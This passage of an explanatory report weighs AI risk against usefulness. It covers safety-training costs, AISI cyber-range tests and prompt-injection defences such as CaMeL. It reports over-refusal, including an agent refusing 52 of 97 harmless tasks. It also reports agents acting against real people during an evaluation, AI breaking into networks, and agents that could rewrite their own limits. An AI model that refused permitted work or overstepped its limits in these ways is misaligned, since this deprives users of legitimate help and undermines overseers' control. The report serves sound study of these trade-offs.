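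However, use can change within months even in one product. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In 56% of sessions, people were mainly writing, fixing or testing code, or directing other agents. In another 17% they were operating software, such as by installing, configuring or monitoring it. They were planning or working to understand an existing system in 14%, and analysing data or writing documents in 13%.

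Over the seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software rose from 14% to 21%. The rise in operating software matters for risk because an agent that changes the settings of a live system can cause an outage immediately, whereas colleagues can review code an agent has written before anyone runs it. Writing and data analysis also roughly doubled, from about 10% to 20%, and some of that work is as harmless as correcting an essay, so use has spread toward both higher-risk and lower-risk tasks.

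The same study shows that autonomy and usefulness can rise together. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from users with expert knowledge of the task, compared with about five for novices. Sessions by users with at least intermediate knowledge ended in verified success (backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests) 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. A longer chain of actions isn't necessarily more dangerous in such cases, because the people who delegate more also know better what to check, but the same chain could be riskier if a novice had started it.

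Anthropic used classifiers to infer all of this from transcripts. The study excludes sessions in which nobody interacts with the agent while it works, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity. A human is least likely to notice a problem in those sessions.

### Ratings of 609 computing tasks

The 609 tasks in the study by Chawla and colleagues come from O*NET, an American database of occupations, and cover 27 computer occupations, from video game designer to penetration tester (someone who attacks a company's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses). Each of the six AI models scored every task from 0 to 5 on both risk and reward. Risk is how much the potential harm increases when an expert does the task with AI instead of alone. Reward is how much time or money using AI saves at the same quality, after subtracting the effort of finding and correcting its mistakes.

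The researchers averaged the six models' scores. They called an average of up to 2 low and an average of at least 4 high, with everything between them medium:

| | Low reward | Medium reward | High reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1 | 34 | 39 | 74 |
| Medium risk | 4 | 224 | 233 | 461 |
| High risk | 3 | 70 | 1 | 74 |
| Total | 8 | 328 | 273 | 609 |

Only 12% of tasks were low-risk. Of the 273 high-reward tasks, 39 were low-risk, 233 were medium-risk and one was high-risk. Most of the useful work was therefore not low-risk, though almost all of it avoided the highest risk category. The high-risk task was gathering information about cyber threats to identify vulnerabilities, where AI can save a lot of time by summarising large amounts of public material.

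The trade-off between risk and reward appears mainly among high-risk tasks. About 53% of low-risk tasks and 51% of medium-risk tasks had a high reward, compared with 1% of high-risk tasks, most of which involved computer security.

Part of that fall comes from how the researchers defined reward, which subtracts the time people spend checking the AI's work. Suppose AI saves six hours on each of two tasks, one harmless and one dangerous. Checking takes one hour on the harmless task and four on the dangerous one, because a missed error would be serious. The net saving is then five hours on the harmless task and two on the dangerous one. The researchers also instructed the models to rate a risk at 4 or more if it was high and people couldn't easily detect it. This strengthened the link between higher risk and lower reward, because errors that are hard to detect also take longer to check for.

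The definitions don't completely determine the result, since one worked example in the instructions, assessing liability for insurance claims, scored 4 for both risk and reward. Still, the table can't show whether dangerous tasks would be valuable without any precautions. It is more useful to a firm that would check the AI's work anyway and wants to know how much it would still save.

Two real tasks show the extremes. Writing project progress reports, a task done by software developers, scored 4 for reward and 1.83 for risk. The developers know what they have done, so they can quickly correct a wrong date. Modifying the files that control access to a company's systems, a task done by information security analysts, scored 1.83 for reward and 4.5 for risk. A setting can look correct and still let the wrong person in, so an expert has to check nearly everything.

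The share of low-risk tasks also depends on which model rates them. Qwen3-80B's risk scores averaged 2.22, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 3.63 for the same tasks. Averaging scores from such different raters tends to push tasks towards the middle, so 12% is a rough figure.

Six human experts reviewed 90 of the tasks and agreed with the models on reward in 97% of cases and on risk in 93%. But the experts saw the scores and a summary of the reasoning before they responded, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent ratings would have been. A comparison with a separate survey of workers is more informative. Among 144 of the tasks, the gap between reward and risk was smaller where workers said the task required more expertise or involved more uncertainty. The gap had no clear relationship with outside experts' ratings of how well AI could automate the task.

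People's use of Claude fits the ratings fairly well. Of the ten computing tasks most common in Claude conversations, eight were medium-risk with high reward, one was low-risk with high reward, and one was medium on both. High-risk tasks hardly appeared. But people may not be choosing tasks by weighing risk against reward, since most of the ten involve writing or correcting programs, which people would presumably ask for often anyway.

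Computing may also have an unusually favourable balance of risk and reward. When the researchers applied the method to 108 occupations in healthcare and law, risk scored higher than reward in 99. Emergency physicians scored 4.59 for risk and 2.18 for reward, and judges scored 4.63 and 1.81. Most of the nine exceptions were administrative or support roles, such as paralegals and medical transcriptionists.

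The risk and reward scales have no common unit, so one score can't be subtracted from the other, and this result doesn't mean that AI would do more harm than good in 99 occupations. Some low reward scores also have little to do with risk. Surgical assistants had the lowest reward score, 0.95, and much of their job is physical work that a language model can't do. For lawyers, the scores were 3.97 for risk and 3.36 for reward, which suggests that AI could be fairly useful to them but also fairly dangerous.

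The reassuring figures about agents may not last, because they depend on which fields use agents. Nearly half of agents' tool calls came from software engineering, where people can test the results. Anthropic expects riskier and more autonomous uses to become more common as agents spread to other industries. Using more agents in medicine and law could lower the share of low-risk actions even if agents became no more capable.

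### The EU's legal tiers

Lawmakers have to draw the line between risky and harmless uses of AI before they have good data. The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. The next tier, high-risk uses, includes hiring, credit scoring, policing, the control of critical infrastructure, and safety components in products such as medical devices. Companies that sell these systems have to manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. In a third tier, companies only have transparency duties, such as making clear to people that they are talking to a chatbot. Everything else, including spam filters and most video games, has almost no special duties.

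Because one general-purpose model can be used in all of these tiers, the Act regulates the developers of such models as well as specific uses. Developers must document how they built the model and give information to the companies that use it. The Act classifies the most powerful models as posing "systemic risk" and presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents.

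The share of AI systems that are high-risk under the EU's AI Act is uncertain. The European Commission estimated 5–15% when it was preparing the law. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, sorted 106 business systems and found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not. It couldn't clearly classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share of its sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

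Both estimates came before agents were common and before the final text of the Act, which exempts some systems that perform only narrow tasks in a high-risk field. They also count each system once, however many people use it. In 2026 the EU delayed the duties for high-risk systems, so it will take longer to find out how companies classify their products when misclassifying them has legal consequences.

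The legal tiers also differ from tiers of expected harm, because the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The risk that an invoice-paying agent could empty a firm's bank account doesn't by itself make the agent high-risk under the Act, but a simple program that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk. A firm that treated everything outside the high-risk tier as safe could therefore lose a lot of money while complying with the high-risk rules.

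Agents are harder to classify by risk because the risk may come from a single action within a long job. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's actions afterwards isn't enough if they are irreversible and this leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or rights. A human would then need a way to intervene before or during the action, for instance by confirming it. The paper's examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, changes to live databases and emails to outsiders.

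The paper also describes a way to reduce the delays that such oversight causes. Software would track which planned steps depend on the one awaiting approval and let the agent continue with the others. For example, an agent waiting for permission to pay one supplier could keep checking other suppliers' invoices. Otherwise, according to the paper, the delays would give organisations a reason to reduce oversight.

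The agent study, the task ratings and the European estimates partly support the view that most useful deployments are low-risk. The most dangerous category is a minority in nearly all of them: under 1% of actions were irreversible, 12% of computing tasks were high-risk, and an estimated 5% to 58% of systems were legally high-risk. There is much less support for the idea that the rest carry negligible risk, since three-quarters of the computing tasks were in the middle risk category.

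### Biology: a trial with novices

None of these ratings measures the risk of rare catastrophes well, so researchers study those dangers directly, especially biological weapons and cyberattacks. AI companies' capability thresholds also cover these two dangers.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help beginners do laboratory work relevant to making a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks, including handling liquids accurately, growing cells and producing a type of virus that laboratories use routinely. Assessors didn't know which group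 each participant was in.

On the study's main measure, completing the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. At growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI also got further through the other tasks. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a higher share of people with AI than without it.

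Because so few people finished, the team pooled the tasks in a statistical model after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a small decrease or with more than a doubling.

The trial had little power to detect a moderate effect. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would complete the core tasks. With the completion rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI makes no difference, though it is evidence against an effect as large as they had assumed.

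The participants' experience helps explain the result. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners didn't know enough to notice. Both groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. During the study, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

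This measures marginal risk relative to ordinary internet access. Even a modest increase can matter if the possible harm is great enough. Suppose, again with invented figures, that beginners had a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing an epidemic that did €1 trillion of damage. The expected harm would be €100 million a year, and making an epidemic 1.4 times as likely would add €40 million. The same relative increase in success at a harmless task, such as baking bread, would not be a concern.

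Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial tested beginners, who may benefit less than trained biologists, using models from mid-2025. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would involve obstacles the trial left out.

### Cyberattacks: agents that need no help

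For cyberattacks, the evidence from 2026 is much more worrying. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has AI agents attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It also solved 73% of separate expert-level exercises, a kind no model could complete before April 2025.

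That network was small and had no active defenders, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model soon did better, completing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten.

The same report estimates the length of cyber tasks, measured in expert working time, that the best models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Estimates for the longest tasks are imprecise because AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI also limited how much text a model could process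 per task, so the results understate what the models could do.

A harder test followed in December. AISI had spent five months building "Zero Energy", a network with stronger security and no deliberate weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The agents received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it, and they designed experiments and built their own tools.

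Several features of the test made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards and some of Windows' security features, and there were no human defenders. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. But the centre thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because it thinks the models can probably do more than it observed.

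Some people doubt that such abilities lead to disasters. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, they argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe. That counts against the most alarming predictions, but a few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence about rare, extreme harms. Smaller harms have already occurred. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Even testing isn't always safe, since AISI found that agents in one July evaluation had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

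The biology and cyber results aren't directly comparable. The biology trial measured how much AI helps beginners, while AISI's cyber tests measured what an AI can do alone and didn't test how much it would help a human attacker. The models in the cyber tests were also up to a year and a half newer, so some of the contrast may reflect progress in AI rather than a difference between the fields.

Still, there is good reason to expect the risk to differ between laboratory work and network attacks. In a laboratory, someone has to carry out the AI's advice by hand, and a beginner's lack of skill limits what good advice can achieve. An agent that attacks a network can do everything itself, try again within seconds when something fails, and run in many copies for a few hundred dollars each. An attacker with a capable agent needs little more than an internet connection, while a would-be bioweapon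 maker is limited by access to equipment and materials even if the AI's answers are perfect.

Dangerous cyber uses of AI are hard to separate from valuable ones. Software engineering is the largest use of agents, and finding security flaws is a normal part of it. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may begin with the same request. AI developers therefore can't isolate this risk by excluding a whole field. They have to distinguish between users, between targets, or between finding a flaw and using it to attack someone.

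## What safety training and limits on agents cost in performance

Developers can't always tell who will misuse a model, so they apply many safeguards to everyone. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they limit what agents can do. Both can make a deployment less useful. In the experiments below, the loss ranges from nothing to more than half of the tasks an agent could otherwise complete.

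### Early measurements

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, RLHF made the model better at following instructions but lowered its scores on several public tests, including tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by continuing to train the model on ordinary text during RLHF.

In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that RLHF lowered the test scores of small models but maintained or raised those of their largest models. They also found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A model that learned mainly to avoid harm tended to avoid answering questions it could have answered safely.

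According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), safety training "will inevitably" reduce a model's general performance. Some newer results contradict the claim that a loss is inevitable, but there is a good reason to expect one.

### Why safety training can reduce ability

A model uses the same weights to solve equations, write code and decide whether to refuse a request. Training changes those weights in small steps, each of which improves the model's score on the task being trained. A step that makes refusals more reliable can also make the model worse at algebra, because it can change weights the model needs for algebra.

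Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, express this mathematically. Let s be the direction of change that improves safety fastest, and r the direction that improves reasoning fastest. A small step of size η along s then has this effect:

change in reasoning ≈ η × (s · r)

The dot means multiplying the matching components of s and r and adding the results. A positive sum means the safety step also improves reasoning, and a negative sum means it makes reasoning worse.

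For example, suppose a model has only two weights, the direction that improves reasoning is r = (1, 0), and the safety step is s = (−1, 2). Then s · r = −1, so the safety step harms reasoning. Sun and colleagues remove the part of s that points against r, which leaves (0, 2). The new step doesn't harm reasoning and improves safety at 80% of the original rate. The guarantee that reasoning is unharmed is exact only for very small steps, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning that the developer includes in training.

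### Experiments on reasoning models

Some of the largest losses come from training on safety examples alone. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, an open model that reasons step by step before it answers. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one version, each response was a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In the other, the responses came from a dataset called SafeChain and contained long chains of reasoning. The team then tested the model on mathematics and science, and on 1,000 new harmful questions:

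| Stage of training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model more capable but also more willing to give harmful answers. Training it on short refusals then reduced its ability by more than reasoning training had increased it. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to stop thinking early, even on hard mathematics problems.

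SafeChain had mixed results on two other models. A DeepSeek model lost just one percentage point on the science test, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost little because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model and resembled its own reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) similarly has a model write its own safety examples, and reports a favourable balance between safety and reasoning. Other researchers freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

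Sun and colleagues combined their corrected steps with a mixture of safety, reasoning and harmless examples. Their model with 7 billion weights rose from 44.0 to 92.8 on a set of safety tests, while its average on general tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. Its score on one coding test fell further, from 39.8 to 33.7. The models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion weights gained 1.4 and 0.5 points on the general tests.

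The method also gives the model extra practice in mathematics and programming, so these gains don't prove that the safety training itself did no harm to performance. The same practice without the safety examples might have raised the scores further. The method also takes computing power, which Leike would count as a development tax. The team used 1,024 chips to apply the method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. That model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

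Huang's experiment shows that a crude method of safety training can reduce a model's ability, and Sun's shows that a developer can avoid most of that loss. We can't tell from either how much ability the leading companies' models lose, because those companies don't usually release a version without safety training for comparison.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can keep all its ability and still be less useful because it refuses to use it. Researchers call this over-refusal, and they test for it with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Sun and colleagues compared several ways of training the 7-billion-weight model:

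| Safety training | Harmless requests refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3 |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3 |
| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1 |

SafeChain made the model safer and reduced its refusals of harmless requests, but left it fairly unsafe. Methods that made the model safer than that also made it refuse many more harmless requests. RealSafe-R1 refused more of them than either version of SAVeR², and was less safe than the stricter version. Adding harmless examples to SAVeR² more than halved its false refusals but lowered its safety score by three points.

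The general test scores reported for SAVeR² seem to come from the version without harmless examples, because the safety scores reported beside them match that version's. If so, the model that kept nearly all of its reasoning ability also refused almost half of these harmless requests. A developer who checked only mathematics and coding scores would have missed most of the loss in usefulness.

The average user is refused far less often than these percentages suggest, because they rarely ask such questions. If one harmless request in 200 looked suspicious (an invented figure), a 22.3% refusal rate on those would block about one harmless request in 900. A student of computer security, who asks such questions more often, might be refused every day.

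Commercial models also refuse harmless work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 97 harmless tasks involving email, banking, workplace chat and travel. They report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 52. That number probably includes tasks it refused in only some versions of the experiment, since it completed about 67 in the version without extra defences.

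Researchers designed the test to study attacks on agents, and the team suspects that Fable 5 therefore associated it with hostile use and treated the tasks as attacks. The same model completed 88% of a different set of tasks, about maintaining industrial equipment. The 52 refusals are a reason for caution about using Fable 5 in security-related settings, but they are a poor estimate of how often it refuses ordinary work.

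### Answering the safe part of a request

Refusing a whole request withholds useful information when only part of the answer would be dangerous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness in OpenAI's o3 model, which had learned either to comply fully or to refuse. o3 gave a detailed answer to a neutrally worded question about igniting fireworks from a distance, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. A criminal could therefore get the details by wording the question carefully, while a hobbyist who worded it badly could be refused.

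For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this with "safe completions", a training method that judges the answer instead of the request. Other models score each answer's helpfulness h and safety s between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = h × s

To illustrate with invented scores, suppose someone asks how car thieves work. A detailed guide might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for the same reward. An overview of common methods, with advice on protecting a car, might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours the overview. For a harmless question, a full answer can score 1 on both, so training doesn't push the model to hold anything back.

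OpenAI compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one trained to give safe completions and the other to refuse. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 user prompts about illicit behaviour and judged 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. The share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower with safe completion. Reviewers found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other answer more helpful in 30%, with ties in the rest.

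The two versions were equally safe under automatic grading on 620 prompts related to biological risks, but the one with safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. The added helpfulness matters because banning whole topics in biology would block a lot of legitimate research and teaching.

The comparison is well designed, but OpenAI was testing its own method, and part of the gain comes from how it measured helpfulness. The automatic graders gave a bare refusal the lowest score, so a refusal with an explanation and some alternatives could score higher without answering the question. This probably explains much of the gain of more than one point on malicious prompts. The graders also marked slightly more answers to malicious prompts about illegal activity as unsafe, although unsafe answers in general were less severe than before.

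Safe completions sacrifice less usefulness than refusals, but a professional who needs the missing details for legitimate work still doesn't get them. Later research continues to look for better refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, tries to make the model explain its refusals and offer constructive alternatives without changing which requests are allowed.

### Why useful agents are exposed to hidden instructions

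Refusal training mainly targets users' requests. An agent can also do harm when its user asks for something harmless, if someone else has hidden instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. This attack is called prompt injection.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that language models follow instructions in text and can't reliably tell who wrote them. He warns against combining three things in one agent:

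- access to private data;
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written;
- a way to send information out.

An outsider can get an agent to send them private data if the agent reads text from outsiders, has access to that data and can send messages out. The payments agent from earlier sections meets all three conditions, since it reads invoices from strangers, sees the firm's accounts and communicates with a bank. Requiring a valid password doesn't solve this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there.

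Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft, but each is there because it makes the agent useful. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of them in one session unless a human or another reliable check supervises it. Meta's version of the third property is broader, and includes any action that changes something, such as making a booking. Its examples show how the choice affects different agents:

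| Agent | What Meta limits | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | It reads only messages from trusted senders | Help with messages from strangers |
| Web research assistant | It browses without the user's accounts or private files | Research that depends on them |
| Travel assistant | The user confirms every booking and payment | Bookings while the user is busy |
| Programmer on internal systems | It reads only data from approved authors | Quick use of outside code and reports |

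An agent can sometimes keep all three by using them at different times. For example, it could research a topic online, then lose its connection to the outside before it opens private files. But Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't fit some popular uses well, such as background agents that would disrupt people by asking for approval. The rule also doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, such as paying a supplier twice.

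A developer could instead leave the agent as it is and filter out hidden instructions. Willison distrusts this approach because a filter that catches 95% of attacks still lets a persistent attacker through. Filters can also make an agent fail at harmless tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding a filter called PIGuard reduced the share of these tasks that DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

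### How much work agents complete under stronger defences

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, restricts the agent's design instead of trying to recognise attacks. It splits the work between two models:

1. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a program that lists the steps, including any choices between them.
2. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text. It can summarise them or extract facts, but it has no tools.
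3. Ordinary software runs the program and passes the second model's results from step to step without showing them to the first.

If a user asks an agent that uses CaMeL to send a colleague a summary of meeting notes, instructions hidden in the notes might spoil the summary, but they can't add a step such as emailing a stranger. CaMeL can also label data from untrusted sources and restrict where that data may go, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.

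Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents, in which one agent hands out tasks to others. They found a gap. An agent could copy an outsider's text into its instructions to a second agent, which then trusted it. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. These are the shares of harmless tasks that each model completed, with and without the defences:

| Model | Office and travel: no defence | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | Industrial: no defence | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
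|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Most failures happened because the first model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If an email shows that the job needs an extra step, an ordinary agent can add it, but a CaMeL agent can't unless the plan allowed for it. Attackers exploit the ordinary agent's ability to change its plan in response to what it reads.

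In the test, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without the defences, 0.5% with CaMeL and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Whether this reduction was worth losing two-thirds of the harmless tasks depends on what the agent could have leaked.

The trade-off is harder to judge for GPT-5.5, because none of the attacks succeeded against it even without a defence. Multi-CaMeL lowered its performance on the office and travel tasks by about 21 percentage points and brought no measured benefit. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapted their methods have beaten every leading model in a large trial. CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. A company handling medical records might accept a 21-point loss for that protection, while one that only summarises public news has little reason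 to.

Stronger models generally lost less, perhaps because they write better plans. Without the 52 refused tasks, Fable 5's score on the office and travel tasks fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. The pattern didn't hold on the industrial tasks, where Fable 5 lost 20 points and GPT-5.5 lost eight. With around 100 tasks in each set, most individual scores are uncertain by six to ten points either way. The experiments also left out CaMeL's optional rules about where data may go, which could block more attacks but also more useful work.

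Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose more performance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents, and the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. A hypothetical agent that completed 70 of 100 tasks without protection would complete about 40 at best with it. The planner has to prepare for pop-ups, moved buttons and failed clicks without seeing the screen, so its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in an earlier test with simpler tools.

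Even then, an attacker could use a fake button to steer the agent into a bad choice among the steps already in its plan. But the method improved the performance of some small open models by up to 19%. This is weak evidence that the security restrictions themselves help, because the gain may come from better planning, which developers could use without the restrictions.

### Asking for approval less often

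Some safeguards may be safer when they interrupt people less, because a user whose agent asks permission before every action may start approving requests without reading them. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes how the programming tool Cursor tries to avoid this.

Many routine commands run without review because they are on an approved list or run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can affect. A small model checks most of the remaining actions. It can look at the files involved, because their contents may determine whether a command is harmless or destructive. If the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. The user learns of the block only if the agent finds no safer way or the action needs a clearer instruction.

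Cursor says the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show exactly how much friction the system removes. Still, a user who sees fewer requests has more time to read each one.

The safety benefit is harder to judge because Cursor's post doesn't report how many dangerous actions the reviewer misses. Cursor built its tests from 6,122 labelled actions by its own staff's agents, plus artificial examples of rare dangers such as reading secret keys. Auto-review is probably safer than letting an agent act without review and more convenient than approving every action by hand, but we don't know whether it's safer than an attentive person who reads every request.

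Other developers are also reducing approvals. According to Willison, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for three of its subscription plans in 2026.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, think this trend should have a limit. They distinguish five levels of autonomy:

1. The model produces text and has no influence on what the program does next.
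2. The model chooses between paths that people have written.
3. The model chooses which tool to use and what to enter into it.
4. The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

The team collected claims about agents from research, surveys, company material and news, and asked how each level of autonomy affected values such as accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety. They found that benefits can grow with autonomy, since a more autonomous agent needs less guidance and can help people in more ways, but many risks grow too. An invented fact produces a wrong sentence at the first level, but at the fourth the model may base ten further actions on it. They argue that an agent at the fifth level could write code that overrides human control. They conclude that partly autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit. *AI Must not be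 Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position.

This kind of analysis can identify ways for an agent to fail, but not how likely or severe the failures are. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, described in the previous section, agents that checked whether computer systems were working had high autonomy and very low risk. A rule based on autonomy alone would restrict them as much as an agent that controls a bank account.

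Human control also limits how much time an agent can save, because the agent has to wait for approval. Gwern expected companies to remove people from the process for this reason. If Gomes and McPeak are right about approval fatigue, keeping a person in the process may add little safety when that person approves everything.

Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but their list of levels mentions only writing and running code. An ordinary programming agent in a sandbox is therefore fully autonomous according to the list, but not according to the definition if it can't change the sandbox.

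The definition is the more useful of the two because it allows a company to leave an agent programming for hours without approvals, as long as people control its permissions and what leaves the sandbox. The case against full autonomy is much stronger for an agent that can rewrite its own limits, because a single mistake or hidden instruction could remove every other safeguard.

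## What it costs to restrict only the dangerous uses

Safety training and limits on agents affect everyone who uses a model. A developer can instead try to restrict only the requests that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it released one model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, while only vetted users can use Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of them. The release was a large practical test of Ozzie Gooen's idea that burdensome safeguards add little burden on average if they apply to only a small share of tasks.

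### When a model needs extra safeguards

Developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs such safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if a well-funded team developing new weapons could use it in place of the rare specialists they would otherwise have to recruit.

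Anthropic isn't certain that Mythos 5 is a CB-1 model but treats it as one, according to the system card for the two models, which describes the developer's tests before release (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore protects the model with classifiers that screen incoming requests, controls on who gets exemptions, rewards for people who report ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but found this much harder to decide than for earlier models.

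OpenAI's levels for cyberattacks are called High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

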